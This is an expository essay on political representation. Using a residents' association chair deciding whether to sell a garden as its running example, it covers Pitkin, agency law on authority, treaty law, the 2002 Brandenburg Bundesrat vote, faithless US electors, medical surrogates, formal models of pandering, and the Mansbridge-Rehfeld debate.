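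Harel and Malchai's test has an advantage over Pitkin's formula because the chair can find out what her neighbours believe more easily than what is objectively good for them. It is also sometimes stricter. A chair who thinks that money would do the households more good than a garden can claim that her reason concerns their interest, but she could not justify the sale to people who do not value gardens in money. However, the test requires only that the decision be justifiable, so a chair who is keen to sell can easily persuade herself that her neighbours would agree if they understood. She can guard against this by showing them the report and asking. If most of them still refuse, she should suspect that she has misread their reasons.

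A decision that fails the test is not always wrong. Harel and Malchai accept that officials have duties besides representation, such as protecting a minority, and Burke's refusal to persecute Catholics could rest on one of these. But they argue that a member who acts on such a duty against the voters' convictions is not representing those voters. The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld disagrees with them on this point.

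### Pitkin's later doubts

When Pitkin wrote the book, she took it for granted that representation makes democracy possible in a large country. In a lecture some forty years later, she called this assumption profoundly misleading.

Pitkin pointed out that political representation began in England as a duty. The king needed money, so he required each shire and borough to send someone who could commit it to extra taxes. Only gradually did delegates begin to demand that the king deal with their grievances before they consented. Democrats took up representation in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries because the people of a large country could not all meet in one room.

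Pitkin had come to think that Rousseau was right to see representation as a threat to self-government. In her view, representatives now acted instead of the people, and people who left public affairs to professionals felt ignorant and incapable because they had no political experience. She said she had repeatedly heard people defer to the President because he had access to secret information.

Pitkin's later view shows a weakness in using the absence of conflict as a sign of good representation. If the households leave everything to the chair for ten years and stop coming to meetings, they will hardly ever vote against her, and she will seem to satisfy the formula. She might still fail Pitkin's 1967 standard, which also required that the represented be able to form and express wishes, but an observer who looked only for conflicts would miss the problem. Most of the constituents Miller and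 Stokes interviewed knew almost nothing about the bills before Congress, which fits Pitkin's worry but does not show that representation was the cause. People with jobs and families might know as little under any system.

Pitkin thought representation could support democracy if people also took part in politics where they lived. The obstacles she saw were wealth, the scale of public problems and private power, and the way electronic media shape people's ideas. An association of 100 households is small enough to try this kind of local participation. Households that had hired the surveyor themselves and haggled with the builders would be better able to judge the chair's explanation.

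## Whether a vote or consent against instructions is valid, from 1969

A chair can use Pitkin's formula to decide whether to sign, but the buyer needs to know whether her signature binds the households even if she should not have given it. Lawyers have answered this question differently for contracts, treaties, votes and medical treatment, mostly because outsiders can find out more in some cases than in others and because some acts are much harder to undo.

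### What the buyer knew

American lawyers distinguish actual authority from apparent authority. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow although it is not a statute, defines both. Under the definitions reprinted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has shown her that the principal wants her to act that way. Apparent authority depends instead on the reasonable belief of the outsider dealing with the agent. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) notes that in both cases the belief must come from something the principal said or did.

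Actual authority covers more than explicit orders. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent may also do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as she reasonably understands them. A mechanic asked to repair a car's brakes can order the parts, but cannot open a laboratory to invent better brakes. If the households had asked the chair to "deal with the offer", she might at first have reasonably thought she could accept it. Once 70 of them have voted against selling, she can no longer believe they wish her to sign, so she has no actual authority to do so. The surveyor's report does not give her that authority, because the definition refers to what the principal wishes, not what would be good for the principal.

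The buyer from another town can still rely on apparent authority, but the buyer at the back of the meeting cannot, because he heard the count and so has what lawyers call notice of the limit.

A buyer who never heard about the vote but saw a "Save our garden" poster on every gate falls between the two. A reasonable person in his position would ask questions, and he should not ask only the chair. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, says that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the chair assures him that the households have changed their minds, he has only her word for her own authority, so he needs to see the minutes or speak to the households.

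A trampoline park made a similar mistake in New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone*. Someone other than the parent had signed a waiver for a child, who then broke a leg at the park. The park argued that it had reasonably believed the signer had authority to act for the parent. The appeal court refused to enforce the waiver on that ground, given the evidence the park had produced.

Under a related rule, estoppel, a principal may have to honour a contract if it knew that an outsider wrongly believed the agent had authority and took no reasonable steps to correct him, as Open Casebook's *Estoppel* explains. If the association's secretary hears that a buyer is on his way to sign and does not tell him about the vote, the households may lose the garden.

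However, a vote that an outsider knows about does not always limit the representative's authority. Suppose the association's statutes let the chair decide on every sale and make the votes of meetings purely advisory. The buyer at the back could then hear 70 households say no and still reasonably rely on the chair's signature. For the same reason, a vote by a member of parliament with a free mandate counts even when it goes against instructions. An outsider who has heard a clear refusal therefore also needs to know whether the people who refused had kept the decision for themselves.

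### Treaties

A state acts only through representatives, who sometimes exceed their instructions. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 27 January 1980, has two articles on when a state may disown the consent its representative gave.

Article 46 covers consent that violates a state's own law. Suppose a constitution requires parliament to approve any treaty that gives up territory, and the foreign minister agrees to one without asking parliament. The state remains bound unless the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be "objectively evident" to any state that followed normal practice and acted in good faith, according to the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987). Other governments therefore do not have to study every rule of a foreign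 constitution, but they cannot ignore an obvious breach of a basic one.

Article 47 deals with instructions to a particular representative. A government might tell its envoy to accept a fishing treaty only if the treaty exempts one bay. If she accepts it without the exemption, her government can use her disobedience to invalidate its consent only if it had notified the other negotiating states of the restriction before she gave that consent.

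This rule puts the burden on the government, which can most easily prevent the problem. It knows what it told the envoy and can inform the other states, while they have no way of discovering a private instruction. If secret restrictions could invalidate consent, a government that came to regret a treaty could produce one to escape it, and no state could trust another's signature. The rule does not protect the envoy, since her government may still dismiss her.

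Article 47 is stricter than agency law in one respect. Under agency law, a buyer loses his protection if he knows of the limit, however he learned of it, but Article 47 requires notification. As the article is worded, a state that read about the envoy's instructions in a newspaper could probably still hold her government to the treaty. This would be a poor rule for the neighbours who share the garden, because they would have to show that they had told the buyer at the back about the limit, and he might reply that he had only overheard a meeting. The rule makes more sense between governments, which leak, bluff and change their instructions during negotiations, so a rumour about an envoy's orders is weak evidence of what her government will finally accept.

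Under Article 45, a state also loses the right to invoke either ground if it learns the facts and then behaves as if the treaty were valid. Households that learned of the sale and then spent the buyer's money on a playground would have a similarly weak complaint.

### Brandenburg's divided vote

Unlike most legislators, members of the German Bundesrat vote under instructions. According to the Bundesrat's *Plenary Session Voting*, only the government of a Land (federal state) may give these instructions. The minister-president, who heads that government, may not give them alone. The Land's parliament may not give them either, and can only call the government to account afterwards. The Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2004) describes how Land parliaments sought influence over these votes to compensate for the legislative powers they had lost to the federation.

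One member usually casts all of a Land's votes. The cabinet sometimes lets this member support a compromise or respond to new circumstances, which partly answers Burke's complaint that instructions settle the vote before the debate. Bundesrat members also negotiate with Bundestag members on the conciliation committee, where instructions do not apply.

German constitutional lawyers generally hold that a vote in the Bundesrat is valid even if it breaks the Land cabinet's instruction. The leading case on Bundesrat voting, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 2002*, did not decide this point because the Land in question had given no instruction. The case concerned a vote on an immigration bill on 22 March 2002, which the court reconstructed from the minutes.

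Brandenburg had four votes and a coalition government whose partners disagreed about the bill. Jörg Schönbohm, the interior minister, told the chamber that their coalition agreement called for an abstention. An abstention has the same effect as a no, since the Bundesrat needs an absolute majority to approve anything. Schönbohm said he would vote against the bill and asked the presiding officer not to question him further. When the clerk called Brandenburg, another minister, Alwin Ziel, answered "Yes" and Schönbohm answered "No".

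The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets a Land cast its votes only as a block. Klaus Wowereit, who was presiding, declared that Brandenburg had not voted uniformly. He then asked its minister-president, Manfred Stolpe, how the Land voted. Stolpe said yes, and Schönbohm called out, "You know my view, President!" Wowereit recorded a yes amid shouts that he was breaking the constitution. Brandenburg's four votes brought the bill to 35, exactly the number it needed.

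Six Länder challenged the resulting Act, and the Court declared it void. It held that a presiding officer may ask again when a vote is unclear, but not when a Land plainly has no common position and nobody can expect one to emerge during the ballot. Stolpe's office gave him no power to overrule his colleagues in the chamber. The Court contrasted the case with a vote in 1949, when two ministers from North Rhine-Westphalia had contradicted each other and nobody could tell what their cabinet had decided. In 2002 Schönbohm had explained his position from the podium, so there was no confusion to clear up when Wowereit asked Stolpe how Brandenburg voted.

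Two of the eight judges, Lerke Osterloh and Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, dissented. They thought Wowereit's question had opened a new round of voting, in which Stolpe said yes and Schönbohm no longer cast a clear vote against. They pointed out that the Bundesrat repeats at least one ballot in roughly half its sessions, often without anyone giving a reason, and argued that Brandenburg had a right to correct its vote. Representatives do sometimes give way at the last moment, and an outsider shouldn't then hold them to an earlier refusal. But the majority replied persuasively that even if Wowereit had been entitled to ask again, he should have asked Schönbohm as well. His answer would have shown whether he had given way.

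The six Länder had argued that a cabinet's instruction has no effect on the votes its members cast, while the federal government argued that instructions bind them. The Court left this open, but its account of the procedure fits the general view among lawyers. The presiding officer takes one member's vote as the vote of the whole Land unless another member from that Land votes differently. He must go by what members say in the session and does not have to check what the sixteen cabinets decided. A Land that fears disobedience can send a second member to object.

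The Court gave its judgment two weeks before the main provisions of the Act would have come into force, so few people had yet made plans based on it. This made the decision much easier to carry out than it would have been five years later, though the judges did not base their decision on it. The ruling still governs divided votes. The Bundesrat (2025) reissued its rules of procedure in May 2025, and their sections on plenary voting do not cover such votes. Under these rules, the chamber's decisions still take effect only at the end of the session, which leaves some hours to notice a mistake.

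### Fining an elector or replacing one

Americans choose their president through electors, whom each state appoints according to its popular vote. Most states require electors to pledge to vote for their party's candidate. In 2016, electors in Washington and Colorado broke this requirement, and the two states responded differently.

Three of Washington's electors had pledged to vote for Hillary Clinton, who had won the state, but voted for Colin Powell. They hoped that electors from states Donald Trump had won would also defect and deprive him of a majority, but only seven electors in the country defected. Washington fined its three $1,000 each, but their votes for Powell stood. In Colorado, Micheal Baca voted for John Kasich. According to Ballotpedia's *Chiafalo v. Washington*, the secretary of state removed him, discarded his vote and appointed a replacement, who voted for Clinton.

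The electors argued that the Constitution gave them a right to vote as they wished. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020) and upheld the fines. On the same day, in *Colorado Dept. of State v. Baca* (2020), it reversed a lower court that had found Baca's removal unconstitutional. States may therefore use either fines or removal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Rules for Electoral College* (2020) summarizes the decisions.

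Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority in *Chiafalo* that a state's power to appoint electors includes the power to set conditions, unless something else in the Constitution forbids them. The electors argued that words such as "elector" and "vote" imply a free choice. Kagan answered that a proxy who follows the principal's clear instructions still votes. Alexander Hamilton had expected electors to deliberate, but the framers did not write this into the Constitution. They knew that Maryland made its own electors swear to follow their "judgment and conscience", yet they included no similar language. In practice, electors have been delegates from the start. When one elector defied his party in 1796, an angry voter complained that he had chosen the man "to act, not to think".

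This history supports the states' power to bind electors better than it supports the delegate view of representation in general. A voter who sees only the names of presidential candidates on the ballot has not chosen an elector for his wisdom, whereas Burke's voters at Bristol knew whom they were sending to Parliament.

If an elector is only fined, the disobedient vote still counts, as Elbridge Gerry thought in 1789 that it should. A fine deters electors who care more about $1,000 than about the result, but an elector who believes that his vote could keep a dangerous man out of office may be willing to pay it. Replacing the elector protects the voters' choice directly, and Washington has since repealed its fine in favour of replacement. By the time of the ruling, 15 states had some sanction, and nearly all of them replaced the disobedient elector.

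Replacing someone who votes against instructions is practicable for electors but would be unworkable for most legislative votes. An elector's pledge normally leaves one permissible choice, so an official can see at once whether he has broken it. The state can seat a substitute before it sends the result to Congress, and Congress does not have to investigate what anyone promised. A member of Congress casts hundreds of votes, often without any instruction, on bills that change as members amend them. An official who tried to cancel disobedient votes would first have to decide what counted as disobedience.

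Even a pledge to support one named person can stop making sense if that person dies. The Democratic candidate in 1872, Horace Greeley, died shortly after election day, and that election accounts for more than a third of the faithless votes in American history. California and Indiana free electors from their pledges if their candidate dies. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether a state could require electors to vote for a candidate who has died.

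Congress has had little reason to decide whether to reject faithless votes. About 180 of the more than 23,000 electoral votes cast have been faithless, and none has come close to changing a result. Members have challenged only one, which Congress counted, but that elector's state had no law against faithless voting.

### Surrogates who contradict the patient

A surrogate makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot make them. Suppose a woman writes, while she is well, that she refuses blood transfusions even if she will die without one. Two years later she is unconscious after an accident, and her brother tells the doctor to give her a transfusion.

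In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal that covers the treatment has the same effect as if the patient were awake and refusing. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. If the woman's document meets these conditions, the doctor must not give the transfusion, whatever her brother says. Even if it doesn't, being her brother gives him no power to consent for her.

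The answer can change if she appointed him her attorney for health decisions. If she did so after writing the refusal, and gave him authority over the same treatment, the appointment overrides the refusal. If she appointed him first, the refusal stands. A clinician therefore has to check the dates of the two documents as well as their contents.

A doctor who treats a patient despite a refusal is liable for ignoring it only if she was satisfied at the time that it was valid and applicable. A doctor who withholds treatment is not liable for doing so if she reasonably believed that a valid and applicable refusal existed. While a court resolves a genuine doubt about a refusal, the doctor may give treatment that keeps the patient alive. This last rule favours the mistake that can still be corrected, although a patient who did refuse may regard an unwanted transfusion as a grave wrong that no later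 ruling can repair.

Many known wishes fall short of a formal refusal. A man may have told his daughter for years that he would hate to spend his last months in hospital. If she is his attorney and agrees to another long admission, his remark does not cancel her authority, but she must act in his best interests and take his past wishes into account. A clinician who thinks she is ignoring them should raise it with her and can ask the Court of Protection to decide. In the United States, the rules vary by state. The Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act of 1993, a model law that some states adopted, requires surrogates to follow the patient's instructions and other known wishes. It protects clinicians who comply in good faith with a person who appears to have authority, but a clinician who has the patient's contrary instruction would struggle to claim that protection.

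The garden's buyer owes the households little beyond honest dealing, so he may accept the chair's signature and hope it is valid. But the clinician owes the patient care, so she cannot treat a known refusal merely as a risk that someone may later challenge the consent.

### The cost of undoing the act

The outsider's knowledge and the clarity of the breach usually support the same verdict. A buyer who hears 70 households refuse knows of a clear breach, while neither condition is met if he has read only the association's notice. Cases are harder when someone has already relied on the act. If the out-of-town buyer learns of the vote an hour after signing, cancelling the contract might mean only that he made the journey for nothing, and the households could offer to pay for it. If he learns of it after building six houses and selling them to families, voiding the sale would harm the families,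 who had even less reason than he did to suspect anything. The buyer at the back of the meeting could build the same six houses, but he took that risk knowingly, and a rule that rewarded him for building quickly would encourage others to do the same.

Before the act, the outsider also has to weigh how long asking would take against the harm a mistake would do. Wowereit could have asked Schönbohm a question in ten seconds. The garden's buyer can wait a week for another meeting. A doctor with a bleeding patient may have only a few minutes, which is why the law lets her act while in doubt, but a shortage of time alone does not let her override a refusal she knows is valid.

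If the out-of-town buyer keeps the garden, the households may still be able to claim their loss from the chair.

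## When independence serves voters, and how the two types were split up, 2001–2011

Whether the chair was right about the wall doesn't affect whether her signature binds the households, but it may affect what she owes them. Pitkin's formula lets her defy them for a good reason that concerns their interest, and a surveyor's report could give her one. From 2001, economists and political scientists used small mathematical models to work out when a representative's better information helps voters and when her wish for re-election stops her from using it.

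### How good the information has to be

Suppose voters think policy A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and policy B a 40 per cent chance. In 1,000 such decisions, A would be right in 600 and B in 400. Their representative also receives a private signal, such as an expert's report, that is right 80 per cent of the time. It favours B in 320 of the 400 cases where B is right and in 120 of the 600 where A is right. B is therefore right in 320 of the 440 cases where the signal favours it, or about 73 per cent, so in those cases she serves the voters better by choosing B, even though they favour A.

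If the signal is right only 55 per cent of the time, it favours B in 220 of the 400 cases where B is right and in 270 of the 600 where A is right. B is then right in only 220 of the 490 cases where the signal favours it, so A is still more likely to be right, with a probability of about 0.55. The representative should therefore do what the voters want, even though she has information they lack.

With two options, a signal justifies departing from the voters' view only if its reliability exceeds their confidence in that view. If voters are 60 per cent confident in A, someone who always followed a signal that is right 55 per cent of the time would be right less often than someone who ignored it and always chose A.

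The chair cannot tell from the vote how confident the households were. Seventy out of 100 voted to keep the garden, but each of the 70 might have been nearly undecided. Many weak opinions can still add up to strong evidence. Suppose each household had examined the wall separately, with a 51 per cent chance of judging correctly, and there was no other evidence either way. A 70–30 vote would then make the majority about five times as likely to be right as wrong. An 80 per cent signal for selling makes selling only four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the vote would be slightly stronger evidence than the surveyor's signal. But if the 70 households were all repeating what one neighbour told them, their vote would be worth no more than that neighbour's opinion. The chair therefore has to find out how the households reached their view before she relies on her report.

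All of this assumes that one policy is right for everyone and that the representative wants to find it.

### Why a representative may follow opinion against the evidence

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001) modelled an executive, such as a president, who wants to win re-election and knows more about policy than voters do. Voters are unsure how competent the executive is, and a competent one has better information. Voters may or may not learn how the policy turned out before the election.

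The garden association illustrates how this produces pandering, or doing what is popular against one's own information. Suppose half of all chairs are experts, who always know what is right, and half are novices, whose signals are right 80 per cent of the time. The households think there is a 60 per cent chance that keeping the garden is right. If every chair acted on her information, experts would keep the garden 60 per cent of the time and novices 56 per cent. A chair who kept it would therefore look about 52 per cent likely to be an expert, and a chair who sold it about 48 per cent.

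A novice whose signal favours selling is 73 per cent sure that selling is right. But if her challenger has an even chance of being an expert, and the households learn nothing about the result before the election, she wins by keeping the garden and loses by selling it. If she cares only about winning, she will keep it unless the households have at least a 69 per cent chance of learning the result in time. An article about Shotts's research (Stanford GSB, 2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters demand evidence that an unpopular decision worked, but accept a popular one without it.

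The pressure to pander goes away if one candidate is well ahead. If the challenger has only a 40 per cent chance of being an expert, the chair wins whatever she decides, unless the households learn that she was wrong. If the challenger's chance is 53 per cent, the chair loses whatever she decides, unless they learn that she was right. In both cases she does best by doing what she thinks right, as long as the households are equally likely to learn the result of either decision. Novices also cannot all pander, because if the households expected every novice to keep the garden, they would take a sale as proof of expertise.

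Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts also found that an executive sometimes has an electoral reason to adopt a policy that is unpopular and bad for voters. Suppose the chair is trailing the stronger challenger, and the households would see the results of a sale before the election but would not know for years whether keeping the garden had been wise. She can win only with a visible success, so she may sell even though she thinks selling is probably a mistake. Voters therefore can't treat defiance alone as evidence of good judgement.

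#### Doubts about aims

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole studied voters who doubt an official's aims instead of her competence. Every official in their model knows which policy is right, but some want the opposite of what informed voters would want. The official makes one decision in each of two terms. She values both making the decision she prefers and holding office. In the second term she faces no further election, so she does as she likes.

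If voters learn nothing about the result of the first decision before they vote, an official who cares more about a second term than about that decision always makes the popular choice. Voters learn nothing about her aims from this choice, because she would make it whether or not she shared theirs.

An official who cares more about the first decision does what she prefers, and voters re-elect her only if that was also the popular choice. Suppose 70 per cent of possible officials share the voters' aims, and voters are 60 per cent sure that policy A is right. An official who chose B is about 61 per cent likely to have been right. Voters sensibly replace her even though she was probably right, because a newcomer is 70 per cent likely to share their aims.

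With these numbers, Maskin and Tirole's formulas give the following results.

| Who decides | Average number of right decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, in two referendums | 1.2 |
| An official who never faces re-election | 1.4 |
| An elected official who cares more about the first decision than about a second term | about 1.44 |
| An elected official who cares more about a second term, when voters learn nothing in time | 1.3 |
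| The same official, when voters are likely enough to learn the result in time | 1.7 |

The official who panders does worse than one who never faces voters, because in her first term she only follows what voters already believe. If voters were 80 per cent sure of A instead of 60, referendums would average 1.6 right decisions, more than any official would except the one whose results voters are likely to learn. So the case for independence is weakest on issues that voters already understand well. Maskin and Tirole expect these to include questions that are mainly about basic values.

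The last row depends on how much the official wants to stay. If she values a second term twice as much as getting her way in the first, voters need a better than even chance of learning the result before the election. If their chance is below a quarter, she may always make the popular choice. When voters learn the result quickly enough, even an official with different aims does the right thing in her first term, wins re-election, and then does the wrong thing in her second.

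Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators can help by telling voters more about results. The households could ask a second surveyor to publish a report before the election. They also expect officials to pander less on momentous decisions, such as whether to go to war, because an official cares more about being the person who got them right. A chair may care enough about the sale of the only garden to risk her post over it, but a chair with bad aims will take the same risk to achieve them.

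If officials in the model have to pay for information, a chair who expects to follow the households' opinion anyway has little reason to hire a surveyor and a good reason to take a poll. Maskin and Tirole admit that they may overstate this problem, because they assume that voters' beliefs don't help in finding out what is right. The merchants who told Burke about the duty on Indian corn are a counterexample to that assumption.

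Pandering can be harmful even when voters know exactly what they want, if a minority suffers as a result. Suppose a majority always favours one kind of measure. Seven times out of ten the measure brings a net gain of 10, and three times out of ten it hurts a minority so badly that the net loss is 40. Always following the majority produces an average loss of 5, although the majority ought to prevail in most cases. An official who weighed everyone's interests would refuse in the three bad cases, unless she wanted above all to keep her post. This supports Burke's refusal to restore the penalties on Catholics. In Maskin and Tirole's model, it also supports giving such decisions to judges whom voters cannot remove, which goes further than Burke needed to go.

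Maskin and Tirole cite some evidence that elections affect officials' decisions. Besley and Payne found that employees filed discrimination charges more often in American states where judges faced re-election, and attributed the difference to the judges' incentives. That suggests elected judges are more generous to employees, but showing that they pander would require knowing that they thought the popular ruling was wrong. Matsusaka (2025) tested theories of selection and electoral accountability on legislators' votes.

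#### When voters doubt both

Fox and Shotts (2009) let politicians differ in both competence and policy preferences, so a voter may have to choose between an able politician with different aims and a less able one who shares the voter's aims. They found that voters who care most about competence encourage representatives to act as trustees, and voters who care most about shared aims encourage them to act as delegates. If the households mainly want a chair who loves gardens, selling the garden will look like proof that she doesn't, however good the surveyor's report, so she is safer doing what they want.

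Voters are most likely to select for competence when they have little doubt about a politician's preferences, even if those preferences differ from their own. If everyone knows that the chair cares less about gardens than her neighbours do, they learn little about her aims from a decision to sell, and they can judge her on whether it turned out well. This weakens a common argument against trustees, that voters would reward independence only in someone who agrees with them. It also gives candidates a reason to be open about their views before an election, although those with unpopular views may not get elected.

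#### Rivals and colleagues

Competition can also distort how candidates use information. *Information Revelation and Pandering in Elections* (2024) describes two candidates who each receive private information and then propose a policy. They have an incentive to "anti-pander" by overreacting to their own information, rather than to lean towards what voters already believe.

To see why, suppose the households expect repairs to the wall to cost £10,000. Two candidates for chair each consult a builder. One hears £16,000 and the other £14,000, and each builder's figure is as reliable as the households' guess. Each candidate's best estimate is halfway between that guess and her builder's figure, so an honest budget would be £13,000 for one and £12,000 for the other. The households can work out both builders' figures from these budgets and average them with their own guess, which gives about £13,300,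 so they prefer the higher budget. Each candidate therefore gains by proposing a budget further from the households' guess than her own information justifies.

Legislators also have to persuade one another. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* extends the study of pandering from a single executive to politicians who deliberate privately and answer to different constituencies. Under some conditions, these politicians have an electoral incentive to misrepresent their evidence so that their colleagues adopt a popular policy. This weakens Burke's case for leaving the decision to those who hear the debate, because members who are free from instructions may still conceal what they know for fear of their voters.

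### Mansbridge's four forms

An election can work by selection, where voters choose someone who already shares their goals, or by sanction, where the threat of dismissal makes a representative behave. In Maskin and Tirole's model, re-election works purely by selection when the official cares little about office, and purely by sanction when she cares a great deal and voters learn quickly. Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) distinguished four forms of representation that use selection and sanction differently.

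In promissory representation, candidates make promises and voters check whether they kept them. A chair who promised to keep the garden and then sells it has failed, even if the price was excellent. In Maskin and Tirole's model, binding promises make matters worse if candidates will promise anything to win, because they then pander in both terms. But promises are very useful if candidates promise only what they want to do. If 70 per cent of candidates share the households' aims, about 70 out of 100 would then pledge the best policy, so the households could find it by counting pledges.

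Anticipatory representatives try to do what voters will approve at the next election, whatever they promised at the last one. The officials who pander in these models are anticipatory representatives. How well this serves voters depends largely on what voters know when they vote. The chair has an incentive to look after the wall if it will collapse before the election, but to spend the money on flowers if it will collapse a year after.

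A gyroscopic representative acts on her own principles, common sense and conception of people's interests, as a gyroscope keeps its orientation when its frame tilts. Voters control her mainly by choosing her. If the households elect a passionate gardener, they may never need to give her orders about the garden. The danger is that she will be just as single-minded when she disagrees with them, and threats will have little effect on her.

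In surrogate representation, a legislator represents people outside her own district. On the town council, our chair might speak for residents of a street that has no association. Burke acted as a surrogate when he argued for Irish Catholics, who could not vote for him or anyone else. The people a surrogate speaks for did not elect her and can't vote her out.

Mansbridge considers all four forms legitimate, but argues that only promissory representation meets the usual standard of democratic accountability, in which we compare one representative with her own constituents. She proposes judging the other three by standards that apply to the whole system and depend mostly on the quality of deliberation. We might ask whether an anticipatory chair and the households learn from each other between elections. For surrogates, we might ask whether the twelve chairs on the council together voice the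 concerns of everyone in the town.

Mansbridge's standards are better than a count of kept promises for judging a parliament, but they are harder to apply to a single disputed act. Suppose the chair promised to keep the garden, then sold it because she correctly expected the households to be grateful by the next election. She has broken a promise and also represented them well in the anticipatory sense. Households that had planned their lives around the promise would still have a complaint, and we can't decide how much weight that complaint deserves just by accepting that both forms of representation are legitimate.

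### Rehfeld's three distinctions

Andrew Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) criticized Mansbridge's categories and the older division between trustees and delegates for combining separate distinctions. He proposed asking three questions about any decision maker. First, does she aim at the good of the whole or of a part? Second, does she rely on her own judgement about how to achieve that aim, or on someone else's? Third, how responsive is she, meaning how readily does the prospect of punishment or reward move her? Responsiveness has a different meaning in Pitkin's formula and in studies of roll calls.

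Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how each one applies to the chair when the town council votes on a road across the garden.

| Whose good she pursues | Whose judgement she follows | Effect of sanctions | What she does about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town's | Her own | Weak | Supports it because she thinks the town needs it, even if she will lose her post |
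| The town's | Her own | Strong | Thinks the town needs it, but drops her support if the households threaten to dismiss her |
| The town's | The households' | Weak | Asks them what would be best for the town and follows their answer because she trusts it |
| The town's | The households' | Strong | Follows their view of the town's good, and worries about her post if she strays from it |
| The association's | Her own | Weak | Supports it because she thinks the compensation is worth more to them than the garden, whatever they threaten |
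| The association's | Her own | Strong | Thinks the compensation is worth more to them, but gives way if they threaten her |
| The association's | The households' | Weak | Opposes it because they voted against it and she thinks she owes them obedience |
| The association's | The households' | Strong | Opposes it because they voted against it, and would fear for her post if she didn't |

Rehfeld's first two questions correspond to the focus and style of representation, so his main addition was to treat sensitivity to sanctions separately. This helps to describe Maskin and Tirole's panderer, who forms her own view of the right policy, as a trustee does, but votes for the popular one to keep her job. Someone who saw only her vote would call her a delegate. Miller and Stokes's correlations also could not show whether representatives followed their constituents out of obedience or out of fear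 of losing office.

#### Two paradoxes

Rehfeld used two awkward cases to show that the old terms "trustee" and "delegate" were confused. In both cases, "trustee" has its older double meaning of someone who serves the nation and uses her own judgement, and "delegate" means someone who serves her district and follows its orders.

One case is the instructed trustee. Suppose the households order their chair to put the town's good above their own, and tell her they think the town needs the road. If she votes for it because they said so, she serves the whole town like a trustee but follows orders like a delegate. The other case is the independent delegate. Suppose the households say nothing, and she concludes on her own that the road would harm them and opposes it, although the town would gain. She serves one part of the town like a delegate but uses her own judgement like a trustee.

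Separating focus from style removes both paradoxes, but not a harder version. Suppose the households instruct her to use her own judgement, and she judges that she ought to do whatever they decide at their next meeting. She would then be deferring to them on the basis of her own judgement, which she is using because they told her to. To describe her, we need to separate two decisions, because she relies on the households to decide about the road but on herself to decide whose view of it to follow. Rehfeld's question about judgement has a clear answer only when we specify which decision it concerns.

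### The exchange of 2011

Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, answered that representation is a relationship within a larger system, so a list of one person's characteristics leaves out much of what matters. She wanted researchers to also study the connection between representatives and their constituents, and all representatives together, including unelected ones and those outside legislatures.

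Such a list can miss whether a representative deceived voters to win office. The chair in the first row of the table supports the road for the town's sake and doesn't mind losing her post. She fits that row whatever she told the households when she ran. If she was open about her position, they chose a chair they knew might sacrifice their garden. They have a complaint about how she won only if she deceived them by saying she would protect it.

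Mansbridge also proposed replacing the idea of the trustee with a selection model, in which voters choose gyroscopic representatives and replace them when necessary. These representatives rely mostly on their own judgement and respond little to sanctions. Her proposal usefully gives voters a definite role, because a gyroscopic representative owes her position to people who wanted someone like her, whereas a guardian can look after people who never chose her. However, it combines reliance on one's own judgement with low responsiveness to sanctions, which Rehfeld had separated. The two may often go together, but the models of pandering concern politicians who have their own views and give them up under pressure.

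Mansbridge also explored how representatives' and constituents' perceptions of reality interact with their views about what a representative should represent. A chair who believes that her neighbours never read anything will easily conclude that she should decide for them. If she learned that most of them had read the surveyor's report, she might change her mind about her duty too.

In *The Concepts of Representation*, Rehfeld (2011) replied that the main disagreement was conceptual. He traced it to the attempt to treat representation as Pitkin's "single highly complex concept", and preferred several concepts that bring out its underlying forms. He also denied that concepts should follow only what researchers regularly observe, so failing to find an example of one of his types would not by itself be a reason to reject it.

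Rehfeld is right about the empty types, because a researcher needs a category before she can report that it is empty and ask why. For example, there may be no chairs who rely on their own judgement and are indifferent to the voters because such people never win elections. But Mansbridge has a good reason to focus on combinations that occur, since a voter choosing between two real candidates gains little from a type that neither resembles. Rehfeld's questions are more useful for diagnosing a dispute like the one over the garden, because they show whether the chair and the households disagree about whose good matters, about who judges better, or only about whether threats should influence the chair.

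### Representatives and other decision makers

Rehfeld also concluded that the problem of trustees and delegates concerns decision makers in general and is not specific to representatives. There are good reasons to agree. A resident who votes in a town referendum represents nobody, but she must still decide whether to favour her own street or the whole town, whether to trust her own judgement or a better-informed friend's, and whether to care if her neighbours shun her. A judge or a doctor can face the same three questions.

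It also helps to separate being a representative from being a good one. Rehfeld holds that how someone decides does not determine whether she is a representative, whereas Harel and Malchai hold that an official who acts against people's convictions is not representing them. Rehfeld's view fits the garden example better in one respect, because the households want to say that their representative wronged them, and they could not say this if she had stopped being their representative when she signed.

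Everyone faces the same questions, but it does not follow that everyone should answer them in the same way. A judge should ignore letters from 70 neighbours asking her to convict a defendant, but the chair of 70 households needs a strong reason to sign a sale they have voted against. The eight types do not explain why the chair should give weight to the vote when the judge should give none to the letters.

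Rehfeld could answer that this claim comes from authority, not representation. A gardener the households pay must leave the hedge alone if they tell him to, though nobody would call him their representative. The chair's duty might likewise come from accepting a post the households control. This answer explains why the judge differs from the chair, since her neighbours have no authority over her verdict.

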